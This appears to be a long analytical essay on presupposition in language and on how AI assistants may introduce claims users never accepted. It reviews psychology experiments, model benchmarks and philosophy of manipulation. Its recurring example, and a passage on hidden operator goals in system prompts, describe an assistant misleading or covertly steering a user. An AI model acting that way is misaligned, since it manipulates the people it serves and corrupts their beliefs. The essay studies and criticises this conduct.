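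After a week, the students were wrong more often than right about the things, even when the original sentence had openly stated the falsehood. The average scores were −0.31 for things presupposed in the background, −0.16 for stressed ones, and an estimated −0.14 or so from the model for stated ones. Stating a falsehood may have been a fairly good way of planting it too, or the students may simply have confused combs with toothbrushes. Loftus had a control group that could separate these explanations, but every student in the Italian experiment had heard about the combs in one form or another.

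*Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar task with seven-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults. People in every age group called false sentences true more often when the falsehood was presupposed. Presuppositions kept in the background misled the ten-year-olds, and possibly the seven-year-olds, more than the adults. The immediate effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to Italian postgraduates, but these results don't show how long a false belief lasts.

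### Persuasive and credible

*Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them* (Thoma, Becker and Kißler, 2023) reports three German experiments in which participants read short advertisements or political statements and rated how persuasive they were. The triggers were the German words for "too" and "again", and verbs such as "reveal", which presuppose that what follows is true.

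Each item had two sentences. The first either supported the presupposed claim or was neutral, and the second either contained the trigger or left it out. One advertisement urged readers to replace plastic shampoo bottles with shampoo bars, with or without the words "you too", which presuppose that other people have switched or can. The supporting first sentence mentioned environmentally minded customers who can make the switch, while the neutral one mentioned only the product.

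The next table shows how many points the trigger added on a seven-point scale.

| Trigger | Texts | Participants | After a neutral sentence | After a supporting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "too" | Green advertising | 124 | +0.23 | −0.09 |
| "again" | Remedies sold without prescription | 83 | +0.33 | −0.26 |
| "reveal" and similar verbs | Politicians on equal opportunities | 76 | +0.59 | +0.05 |

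The three gains after a neutral sentence are statistically significant, as is the loss for "again" after a supporting one. The triggers made a text more persuasive only when the reader had to supply the presupposed claim. Thoma and colleagues regard the neutral condition as the realistic one, since advertisers and politicians rarely establish a claim before presupposing it. The assistant's "again" also fits the neutral condition, because nothing in the user's message supported it.

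But the increase was in a rating of persuasiveness. Participants said, for example, whether an advertisement made them want to buy the product, whether it was trustworthy, and whether it could influence consumers. Nobody asked them whether other customers had given up plastic bottles. A reader can think "you too" is good advertising without having an opinion on that. Thoma and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived persuasiveness and suggest that later studies measure changes in opinion or choice.

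Another problem is that none of the three experiments compares a presupposed claim with a plain assertion of it. In the first two, the version without a trigger leaves the claim out. One advertisement promised capsules that "cover the daily need for iron" and the other promised capsules that cover it "again", but neither stated outright that the reader was short of iron. In the third experiment, members of parliament either "reveal" or "claim" that women earn less than men in the same positions. "Claim" leaves the truth open and may suggest some doubt, so it's not surprising that readers found "reveal" more persuasive when they had not otherwise been told about the pay gap.

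Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *The weight of words*. Their 200 participants read five short stories, including one about the Nazca Lines, giant ancient drawings in the Peruvian desert. One version stated that the lines had served as a solar calendar. Others presupposed it, for instance by mentioning that many people are "still not aware that the Nazca Lines served as a solar calendar". Participants then rated a paraphrase of the claim on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

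Peters and colleagues analysed the ratings with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, values above 1 favour a difference from plain assertion and values below 1 favour no difference.

| How the text presupposed the claim | Difference from assertion on the rating scale | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Factive expressions ("know", "realise", "be aware") | +1.4 | 0.33 |
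| Counterfactual conditional ("if the lines had not served ...") | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Change-of-state verbs ("continue", "carry on") | −6.0 | 2.26 |
| Iteratives ("again", "anymore") | −12.3 | 696 |

Factives and counterfactuals were about as credible as assertions, with the data favouring no difference by roughly three to one. There was slight evidence that verbs such as "continue" were less credible than assertions, and overwhelming evidence that "again" and "anymore" were less credible. No trigger was clearly more credible than a plain statement. This was a fair test of whether people trust their own inferences more than what they are told. Peters and colleagues cite a vision study in which people trusted the pattern that the brain fills in at the blind spot over one they actually saw, but they found nothing comparable for language.

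These results differ from Thoma and colleagues' findings on "again" partly because the German advertisements used the word in ordinary affirmative sentences, whereas the Nazca story said that the builders "did not try" something again. A presupposition normally survives negation, but readers may infer it less confidently. In a follow-up with 204 participants, Peters and colleagues varied this kind of context and found that it and the choice of trigger together affected credibility. The two groups also measured different things, and "again" could make an advertisement for iron capsules more appealing while giving readers little reason to believe that they lack iron.

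For the assistant's question about HR, the second measure is the important one because it concerns whether the user now thinks the manager has a record of undermining them. On that measure, "Does your brother realise how badly he treated you?" may be more effective than "again", because "realise" was as credible as a statement. However, the assistant's "again" appeared in an affirmative clause, so the low rating in the Nazca story might not apply.

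Peters and colleagues also found that participants who knew something about a topic were less inclined to accept false information about it (Bayes factor 8.9), whether it was asserted or presupposed. Knowledge seems to protect people generally, so users discussing their own managers are probably less vulnerable than users asking about a medical condition they have only just heard of.

### Who is speaking, and what the question was

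The questions in Loftus's experiments came from a questionnaire, not from anyone in particular. The students had no reason to distrust it, and might reasonably have assumed that whoever wrote it had seen the film. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) suspected that this was why the false presuppositions misled the students. In *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, they tested whether such presuppositions would still mislead people if they came from somebody with a motive to do so.

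In their first experiment, 106 students saw six slides of a staged car accident and then answered 13 questions. Some students got four questions that presupposed objects that weren't in the slides, such as bushes on a corner that might have blocked a driver's view. Others got the same questions with a note attributing them to the lawyer for the driver who hit the other car. Two days later, all the students said which objects they had seen. The control group wrongly reported an average of 0.43 of the four absent objects, compared with 0.94 for the group with the anonymous questions and 0.54 for the group with the lawyer's questions.

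In the second experiment, 111 high-school students read an account of the accident. Some read a version that presupposed three false details, which they believed came from either a bystander or the driver who caused the crash. On average, students reported 1.11 false details after the bystander's account and 0.78 after the driver's, compared with 0.58 in a control group whose account contained none.

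A biased source removed most of the effect in Dodd and Bradshaw's data, which is slightly weaker than their claim that it cancels the effect. Naming the lawyer removed nearly four-fifths of the increase over the control group, and naming the driver removed about three-fifths. The remaining increase was too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size, but it may not have been zero. The lawyer's questionnaire also told students to "consider the source", and few real speakers come with such a warning. Still, the students who had been on their guard answered the other questions much like everybody else, so the warning hadn't simply made them say "no" to everything.

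An assistant has no obvious stake in the dispute with the manager, so a user has little reason to distrust it as they would the lawyer. Yet like the lawyer, and unlike the bystander, it didn't witness anything. Dodd and Bradshaw expected listeners to discount a speaker who couldn't know the facts, but they never tested ignorance separately from bias, since the lawyer had both and the driver had only bias. If suspicion of motives protects people, they may accept what a well-meaning assistant presupposes more readily than what a hostile colleague does, even if the assistant knows nothing about the manager and the colleague knows a great deal.

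Dodd and Bradshaw also had no version in which the lawyer or the driver asserted the false details without presupposing any of them, so they couldn't tell whether suspicion works equally well against assertion and presupposition. Giulia Giunta, Diana Mazzarella and Filippo Domaneschi examined this in *Are Presuppositions Really Misleading?*, a 2025 article in *Mind & Language* that looked at the form of a false claim, its place in the conversation and the reliability of its source. Peters and colleagues summarise the work as showing that the effect of a claim's form depends on how reliable its source is. If so, no single figure can express how misleading presuppositions are, because some speakers will gain by presupposing a falsehood and others will gain little or nothing.

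They also found, according to *At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection* (2026), that people detect false information faster and more accurately when it is at issue, meaning that it is the main point of an utterance. The 2026 study adapted their task for 400 participants, half of whom read in a second language. Each participant read a short crime report and then a conversation between a police officer and an informant, and judged whether the informant's answers were true. The officer's question either asked about the detail the informant got wrong or left it in the background. Participants caught far fewer errors when the detail was in the background, and took longer over those they caught.

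This finding makes the flaw in Loftus's comparison relevant outside the laboratory. Students may have overlooked the mention of the school bus because the question was about the children, and people may overlook many other presuppositions for the same reason. If people check what they have asked about, the user's own request affects which of the assistant's claims they scrutinise. Somebody who asks "Is my manager undermining me?" will examine the answer, but may not examine the same claim when they have only asked for help with an email. An assertion made in passing can escape notice in the same way, so replacing "again" with "She has done this before" wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

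### Less thought or more

Researchers offer two seemingly opposite explanations of why presupposed claims might be persuasive: hearers think too little about the claim, or they do extra work to accommodate it.

The Italian linguist Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri, who co-wrote both studies with the cartoons and short videos, defends the first. *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics* (Lombardi Vallauri, 2021) starts from the idea that people resist when they realise somebody is trying to change their minds. An assertion makes the attempt obvious, whereas a presupposition presents the claim as something the hearer already shares, so the hearer is less inclined to check it. Speech also moves quickly, and a listener who stopped to examine every part of a sentence would miss the next one. Listeners therefore process some parts only shallowly, and background claims are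 obvious candidates.

Lombardi Vallauri supports this with counts of how often speakers and writers convey doubtful claims implicitly, through presupposition, implicature, vagueness or similar means. In a collection of about a million characters of text, such constructions took up 21% of the political speeches and 0.08% of the university lectures. These counts don't show whether the constructions work. Politicians may use them because they work, because politicians think they work, or because political speeches contain more doubtful claims than lectures do.

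Thoma and colleagues describe two studies that recorded the brain's electrical responses to new information, one by Viviana Masia and colleagues in 2017 and the other by Domaneschi and colleagues in 2018. Both concluded that a new presupposition takes more processing than a new assertion. This is evidence against the idea that people process presuppositions shallowly, since one would expect shallow processing to take less effort.

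Thoma and colleagues found signs of extra effort in their third experiment, which tracked readers' eyes. Statements with verbs like "reveal" took 3.8 seconds to read after a neutral sentence and 2.6 seconds after a supporting one. They conclude that the effort itself may persuade, with readers becoming more favourable to a message as they work out what it takes for granted and build that into their picture of the subject. This explanation follows Sbisà's view that presuppositions are assumptions a reader ought to share. On that view, people who care about a topic should be more willing to make the effort. In the experiments, these people found the messages more persuasive overall, but Thoma and colleagues could not show that they responded more strongly to new presuppositions in particular.

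Lombardi Vallauri responds to the brain evidence by arguing that the hearer works hard to fit the claim in, and so has less attention left for asking whether it is true. Thoma and colleagues grant that this might be right. Both sides can then accept that accommodation takes effort, so reading times or brain responses alone can't decide between them. An experiment could test the two explanations by giving people something else to think about while they read. This distraction should make false presuppositions more effective if effort leaves less attention for checking, but less effective if the effort itself persuades people, because the distraction would interfere with it.

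The 2026 experiment with second-language readers comes closest to this, since reading a foreign language usually takes more effort. The second-language readers caught slightly more errors than the native speakers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that any extra effort weakens checking. However, the least proficient of them showed no clear difference between errors in the main point and errors in the background. Proficiency is also an imperfect measure of effort, because people who know a language less well may fail to see which part of a sentence is in the background.

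Another possibility, which fits most of the results, is that shallow processing matters only when the reader has something to check a claim against. The Italian students had just watched the cartoon, so some of them would have realized there were no combs if they had thought carefully. Most people who read about the Nazca lines could not have checked the claim about the solar calendar however hard they thought, and in that case presupposition gave no advantage over assertion. If this explanation is right, presupposing a false claim helps a speaker most with hearers who could have caught the falsehood. No experiment described here tested this directly, and the finding that topic knowledge reduced acceptance of both presupposed and asserted claims counts somewhat against it.

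### Claims about one's own life

Nearly all these experiments used films, advertisements or stories about strangers. A claim about a user's manager is different because the user was there, cares about the answer, and can think back over old meetings for evidence. Loftus does mention one small study of people's own experiences, in which 40 people answered questions about headaches in interviews presented as market research. Those who heard "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 a week. Those who heard "occasionally" instead reported 0.7. Changing one word altered people's accounts of their own lives, though the questions didn't presuppose any headaches and nobody checked later what the participants believed.

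Headaches are fairly easy to recognise, but "undermining" is an interpretation, and a user can remember every meeting correctly and still come to see what happened as undermining. The user's memory therefore protects them less than it would against a false claim about where a meeting took place. However, "again" was among the least credible triggers in the Nazca story.

There is evidence that presuppositions affect what some people believe. The size of the effect depends on the trigger, what the person already knows, whom they think they are listening to and how the researcher measures the effect. The evidence doesn't show that presupposed claims are generally more believable than stated ones. This user's rating of the assistant's reply would be weak evidence of what they believe. A better test would be to ask them a week later whether the manager had ever undermined them before, and to compare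 their answer with those of users whose assistant had stated outright that the manager had, had asked an open question, or had just written the email.

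## How assistants come to presuppose what users have not accepted

When an assistant writes "Now that your manager is undermining you again" to a user who reported only a reassigned project, it may have guessed at the missing history, treated a hint from the user as fact, used a phrase common in that kind of text, or followed an instruction that the user can't see. Many experiments test whether a model goes along with a false presupposition in the user's own question. Very few examine presuppositions that the model introduces, and the most detailed of those concerns political speeches rather than everyday help with an email.

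### Guessing instead of asking

A friend who heard about the reassigned project would probably ask whether anything like it had happened before. Dialogue researchers call this building and checking of common ground "grounding". *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how much grounding people and language models do. An early version, *Grounding or Guesswork?*, called models "presumptive grounders" in its subtitle because their replies seem to presume common ground without first establishing it.

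"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade somebody to give to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then searched both the human and generated messages for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and simple acknowledgements such as "I see". The generated messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain any of these. In the emotional-support conversations, 27.9% of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions and 3.1% were clarifying questions, compared with 10.8% and zero for GPT-3.5.

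Training may be part of the cause. Developers usually train a chat model first on examples of good answers, and then on preferences between pairs of answers. Shaikh and colleagues repeated both stages with a small open model, Mistral 7B, and checked at intervals whether its questions and acknowledgements came at the points where a human had used them. The first stage made no clear difference. During the second, the match with human behaviour got steadily worse. In the preference data, questions were less common in the preferred answers (13.8%) than in the rejected ones (18.4%). Telling GPT-3.5 to ask when necessary didn't solve the problem. It then asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, far more often than the human supporters did, and still mostly at different points.

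Real chat logs show a similar pattern. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed conversations from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users had to clarify in 6% of theirs. The assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant in a comparison dataset. Unrequested advice is likely to contain guesses, because a model that adds three paragraphs on handling a difficult manager has to assume something about what the manager is like.

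The same study turned 1,740 opening messages from WildChat into a test called RIFTS. One message asks what to do about a friend who doesn't want to help. Judging by how the original users continued their conversations, most of the messages called for the assistant to ask a question. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the right kind only 2.22% of the time. All of these models are now old, so the figure is better read as historical than current.

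A model can respond without asking a question and still presuppose nothing. For example, it could draft a neutral email asking the manager why she moved the project, which requires no history. A question can also contain a presupposition. "What do you want HR to do about it?" presupposes that the user wants HR to act, but these studies would probably have counted it as a follow-up question and a sign of good grounding, because it requests more information about what the user has said. The studies show that models often proceed without information they need, but not how often this leads to a claim the user never accepted.

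### Returning the user's own presupposition

A model can also build its answer on a presupposition that the user supplied. Two German studies from 2025, by the same three linguists, tested this with FLEX, a benchmark of false presuppositions about politics.

Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, invented events in which a leading politician from one party took part in another party's conference. One question asked whether the far-right AfD resented that Tino Chrupalla, one of its leaders, had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The course never took place, but Llama 3 8B answered that the AfD had taken it badly. The 1,104 questions combined 23 presupposition triggers with three kinds of sentence, likely and unlikely activities, and eight pairings of parties.

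Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, reversed parties' real positions in the 2024 European election to create 882 loaded questions, such as whether voters had found out that a party favoured a policy it actually opposed. In both studies, each model answered every question three times, and human annotators decided whether each answer rejected the false claim or accommodated it. The table gives the percentages for each, and the remaining answers were too imprecise to count as either.

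| Model | Invented event: rejected | Invented event: accommodated | Reversed position: rejected | Reversed position: accommodated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 10.0 | 38.1 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6 | 50.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4 | 91.5 | 10.4 | 64.1 |

The running text of the first study puts Llama's rejection rate at 50.05%, but its tables support the 15.6% shown here.

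GPT-4o did far better with the invented events than with the reversed positions. Plausibility probably explains much of the gap, since party leaders rarely appear at a rival's conference, but a party could easily hold either view on border controls. In the first study, GPT-4o likewise accommodated 18.1% of the false claims about likely activities, such as giving a speech, but only 1.9% of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. A manager could easily be undermining her staff, so a model may well not challenge a user who presupposes it.

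Ignorance can't fully explain the failures. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked the models about the same positions directly, in the form "Is it true that ...?" Even when GPT-4o answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false presupposition in all three attempts only 52.7% of the time. It was also much better at direct questions when the right answer was "yes" (89.5%) than when it was "no" (63.6%). Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to the way people avoid contradicting each other to spare the other person embarrassment. But a simple bias towards "yes" would produce the same numbers and may be the full explanation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) also uses the theory of human conversation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

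Newer models do better, but unevenly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models available in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims concerning health, science and general knowledge. Each claim was put into five requests of increasing strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article citing evidence. With step-by-step reasoning on, the models failed to challenge between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims. With the strongest wording, they failed to challenge between 37% and 70%.

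Both ranges measure accommodation imperfectly. The first averages in the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing about the claim. The second comes from explicit orders to write in support of a claim, so a model that complies may only be following instructions. But agreement rose with the strength of the wording for both true and false claims, which suggests that the user's apparent certainty affects the answer independently of the facts.

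The model-comparison site Arena describes BullshitBench, a harsher test whose 100 questions use real professional terms but make no sense. Among models from early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly pushed back on 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 on 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 37%. The older GPT-4o did so on 12%. The three models that graded the answers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed about 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is much too wide for slightly lenient grading to explain, so developers can evidently train a model to question what users take for granted.

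Reasoning raised every model's accuracy on false claims by 2 to 13 percentage points in Sathyanathan and colleagues' experiment, but it made several families of models worse at spotting nonsense in Arena's test. Perhaps reasoning helps when the model can recall a fact that contradicts the user, and otherwise only gives it more time to construct an answer. If so, it won't help much with claims about the user's manager, because the model has no facts about the manager to recall.

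A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a question contains a false presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had false presuppositions, to see whether the models were less confident when answering those. Given one faulty question and one sound one, choosing the one answered with less confidence would identify the faulty question only 50% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound worked a little better, but even the best model judged most of the faulty questions sound.

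Assistants should not query every presupposition. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions poorly makes question answering worse overall. A user who mentions that their manager often interrupts also doesn't want to have to prove it before getting advice.

In one respect, all these experiments are about a different problem. A user who asks "How do I stop her undermining me again?" already takes the undermining for granted, so an assistant that does the same adds no commitment the user hasn't accepted, though it may still fail the user by leaving a doubtful belief alone. The assistant adds a commitment only when it returns the claim in a stronger form. For example, if the user writes, "I sometimes wonder if she's undermining me," and the assistant answers, "Since she's undermining you, keep a record," the assistant has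 turned a possibility into a premise. A model that tends to agree with users might well do this often, but the loaded questions in the German studies can't show it, because they already presuppose the false claim.

### Imitating persuasive prose

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people who write to persuade presuppose a great deal. Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, examined what a model does when it writes to persuade. They chose two speeches each by Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Elly Schlein and Giorgia Meloni, mostly about Europe and immigration. In February 2024 they had ChatGPT-4 write a counterpart to each speech. The prompt specified the politician to imitate, the location of the rally, the opening lines, a topic and a length of about 4,000 characters.

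They then looked for "potentially manipulative" presuppositions, meaning those that convey questionable or ideologically loaded content. They found 278 in the sixteen texts, and the ChatGPT texts contained more per thousand words than the real speeches. An earlier study by the same group found the same with ChatGPT-3.5.

The triggers also differed. The politicians relied more on definite descriptions, such as Schlein's "your inhuman decree", which takes for granted that there is a decree and that it is inhuman. ChatGPT relied more on verbs of change. In the speech it wrote for Le Pen, "We must build a Europe that listens" presupposes that Europe doesn't listen now. Garassino and colleagues counted 51 uses of six common verbs of this kind, including "defend", "protect" and "build", in the generated speeches and 18 in the real ones. The generated speeches were also shorter, so the verbs were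 about four times as frequent relative to length.

They suggest that ChatGPT picks up fixed phrases typical of political speech, along with their presuppositions. Most of ChatGPT's presuppositions expressed an opinion on an issue, while the politicians used theirs to attack opponents as readily as to express opinions. ChatGPT's training to avoid hostile language might explain this difference, since the definite descriptions in the politicians' speeches often carried criticism.

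The reliability of the higher frequency depends on how the researchers identified the cases. Two of them coded the texts independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was high on the type of trigger (.82 to .97, depending on the speaker) and lower on the purpose of each presupposition (.43 to .78). They didn't calculate agreement for the first step, which was deciding which presuppositions were potentially manipulative. Instead, they compared their lists, kept the cases both had marked, discussed the others and dropped any they couldn't settle. The total of 278 and the comparison of frequencies both depend on that step. Many people would call it a truism that Europe could listen more, and a stricter pair of coders might have left out many of ChatGPT's stock phrases.

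The prompt also asked for a campaign speech, which calls for a persuasive style, whereas nobody asked the assistant in the running example to campaign against the manager. Ordinary advice could still introduce presuppositions in a similar way, because it has its own stock phrases. "Take back control" presupposes that the user has lost control, and "rebuild trust with your manager" presupposes that there was trust and that something damaged it. A model might use such phrases because they are common in articles about workplace conflict, whether or not they fit the user. This extrapolates from sixteen political texts and an old model, but it is easy to check by reading the advice that current assistants give.

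### Following a hidden goal

An assistant may also presuppose something because somebody wants the user to accept it. An operator, meaning a company that builds a product on a language model, gives the model instructions in a system prompt, which users normally don't see. Suppose a firm that sells employment-law advice tells its assistant to encourage formal complaints. The assistant could say "I think you should complain", and the user could disagree. It could also write "Before you file your complaint, save her messages", which presupposes that the user will file one.

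The operator would only have to give the model a goal, without mentioning presuppositions or even knowing what they are, because the model has already learned from persuasive writing how to make a decision sound settled. The imitation speeches are the closest evidence for this. Playing Le Pen, ChatGPT wrote of a Europe that "defends its borders", and playing Schlein, it wrote of defending an open, multicultural Europe. "Defend" suggests a threat in both speeches, but the instructions determined what was under threat. The responses to Sathyanathan and colleagues' strongest requests also support this. Among the 240 failures they read closely, about 12% involved invented evidence, almost all of it in response to requests to argue for a false claim.

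In both of those studies, though, the person who gave the instruction also read the result, so neither tested an instruction hidden from the reader. Experiments on hidden goals that measure users' final choices don't by themselves show which constructions persuaded them. A single reply also reveals little about the cause, because "Now that your manager is undermining you again" reads the same whether the model guessed or an operator wanted a complaint. A user could learn more by asking another company's assistant the same question.

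### How a presupposition persists

Suppose the user ignores the question about HR and replies, "Not sure yet. Can you just write the email?" The assistant drafts a message to the manager that includes "I was disappointed to lose the project, especially after last time." The user asks for a shorter, less emotional version. The assistant shortens the draft and tells the user, "I've kept the reference to her pattern of behaviour, since HR will need it."

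The user has still said nothing about the manager's past. "Again" required only one earlier incident, but "last time" treats that incident as something everyone remembers, and "her pattern of behaviour" implies several. "HR will need it" also assumes that HR will be involved, although the user had said they weren't sure.

This can happen because the assistant's earlier messages remain in its input. The transcript shows who wrote each message, so a model could in principle trace the claim about the past to its own first reply and detect that the user never confirmed it, but nothing guarantees that it will. When a later reply needs background on the manager, the only background in the transcript is what the assistant put there.

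Summaries can make the claim harder to trace. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so some products replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. A summary of this conversation might read, "The user's manager has repeatedly undermined them. They are considering going to HR." The word "again" is gone, and what it presupposed is now a plain statement that looks like something the user reported. Of the eight possibilities the user's original message left open, the summary leaves two, which differ only in whether the user wants HR to act.

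Some assistants also store information about a user for later conversations. If "has a manager who undermines them" is stored, it may resurface months later, when the user asks for help preparing for an annual review and the assistant replies, "Given your history with your manager, take notes." The user can no longer scroll up and find the "again" that introduced the claim. Objecting in the new conversation may not be enough, because the assistant could use the stored claim again in the next one unless somebody corrects or deletes it. Software that searches summaries for presupposition triggers would also miss the claim, since it no longer depends on one.

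A more careful summary would record who said what: "The user reported that their manager gave a project to a colleague. The assistant suggested that this was undermining, and the user did not respond to the suggestion." This is longer, but a model reading it can treat the suggestion as neither accepted nor rejected.

Direct evidence on persistence is scarce. In the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied in 2025, users were more likely to correct or restate something if they had done so in their previous turn than at the start of a conversation. The probability rose from 0.12 to 0.30 in WildChat and from 0.08 to 0.32 in Bing Chat. An early misunderstanding that stayed in the transcript could produce this pattern, but so could difficult tasks or badly worded requests, which would cause problems throughout a conversation even if the model retained nothing between turns.

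Sathyanathan and colleagues saw errors carry forward within single answers. In 57% of the failures they examined, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 82% of those cases, it then made small mistakes while gathering support for the claim and built on them until it reached a confident, false conclusion. They think models backtrack less readily on factual questions than on mathematical ones, where mistakes are easier to detect. When a claim is about somebody's manager, the model has even less to check it against unless the user objects.

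Researchers could study persistence without human participants. They could put "again" into the assistant's first reply, continue the conversation with scripted user messages, and count how often the earlier undermining appears as fact in later replies, summaries and stored memories. Running the same script without "again" would show how often the model invents that history anyway. A third version, in which the user writes "she's never done this before", would show whether an explicit denial removes the claim or only delays its return.

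## When presupposing counts as manipulation

An assistant that keeps mentioning the manager's "pattern of behaviour" has misled the user, but it may not have manipulated them. People also mislead one another by honest mistake, and we don't call that manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; March 2026 version) sorts most definitions into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

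Four cases bring out the differences between definitions:

- Trivial truth: The assistant writes, "You could ask the HR department how handovers usually work." The employer does have an HR department.
- Honest guess: The assistant writes, "Now that your manager is undermining you again, what do you want HR to do about it?" Nobody has told it to encourage complaints. It has guessed that there was earlier trouble, and the guess is wrong.
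- Sales pitch: The assistant writes exactly the same question, but on the website of a firm that sells employment-law advice. The firm has instructed it to encourage formal complaints.
- Encouragement: The user is also taking an evening course in project management and has talked of dropping out. The assistant writes, "When you've finished the course, ask her for a project of your own." Its developer designed it to keep discouraged learners going.

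Most definitions of manipulation refer to the aims of whoever exerts the influence. It is disputed whether an AI system can have such aims, though *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, argues that technology can manipulate people without them. For these four cases, it is enough to treat the aims of the people who trained and instructed the assistant as its own.

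### Hidden influence and careless influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decisions. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, which are both open. If the manager of a car dealership gets her staff to stay late by offering overtime pay or threatening to sack them, they know why they stayed, whereas manipulated people don't fully understand why they acted as they did.

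On this account, the influence of the word "again" can be hidden even though the word is visible on the screen, because users may not understand how it influences them. Susser and colleagues discuss the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, which work partly by disgust. Smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there, so the influence isn't hidden. It would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink. The sales pitch is like the bribed warnings because the user assumes that a question about HR is meant to help them, and the firm is relying on that assumption to sell advice.

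On this account, manipulation requires intentional hiding, so the honest guess doesn't count. The encouragement is harder to classify. Most adults would recognise "when you've finished the course" as a friendly push, just as they recognise the purpose of a health warning. If the user doesn't recognise it, the assistant has manipulated them, even if finishing is in their interest. In an example from Susser and colleagues, you plan an evening of drinking, though you agree that you shouldn't. Friends who know that you worry about your weight post articles about the calories in alcohol, and you stay sober without realising that they planned this. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though it led you to a better decision.

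Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and repeats similar remarks all weekend until she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. In their view, the daughter either couldn't resist, in which case her father coerced her, or could have resisted but acted on a bad reason.

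Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it. The firm would then have manipulated a user who missed the "again" but not a user who caught it, although it treated them identically. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this. They accept that manipulation has to succeed, but they also call a strategy a manipulative practice if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. By that definition, the sales pitch is a manipulative practice whether or not a user catches the "again".

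Klenk's own definition is that a speaker manipulates somebody if they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Manipulation in this sense isn't always wrong. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them why, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible.

One way to apply the definition is to ask whether the speaker would have chosen the method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk applies this test to reminders from the meditation app Headspace. If the company would have sent them anyway because they keep people using the app, they are manipulative. (Klenk writes that the answer "no" marks them as manipulative, but the definition requires "yes".) The sales pitch is plainly manipulative by this test, since the firm would use any wording that produced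 complaints. The encouragement probably is too, because "when" gives the user no reason to finish the course. The honest guess passes on other grounds, because the assistant was not trying to make the user believe anything about the manager's past.

That last verdict depends on how one describes the assistant's aim. If its developer trained it to win users' approval and never considered whether its replies reveal reasons, many of its replies could meet both conditions. Klenk suggests that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most AI systems couldn't comprehend causes, let alone reasons. That premise looks much weaker for current models than it did in 2021. If the premise were true, the definition would also no longer distinguish the honest guess from the sales pitch.

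### What happens to the user's reasoning

Other definitions concern what the influence does to a person's thinking. In his book *Manipulation* (2025), the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as influence that introduces a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. He defends this view again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), which the Journal of Practical Ethics has accepted along with a commentary by Shlomo Cohen.

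The mistake can be in a belief, an emotion, or what someone pays attention to. In a 1996 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle wrote that an emotion can go wrong by being inappropriate to the situation, and attention by dwelling on something less relevant to the choice. The question about HR could cause all three mistakes. The user might wrongly believe that the manager has a history, become angrier than one handover warrants, and think about HR when they had come for help with an email.

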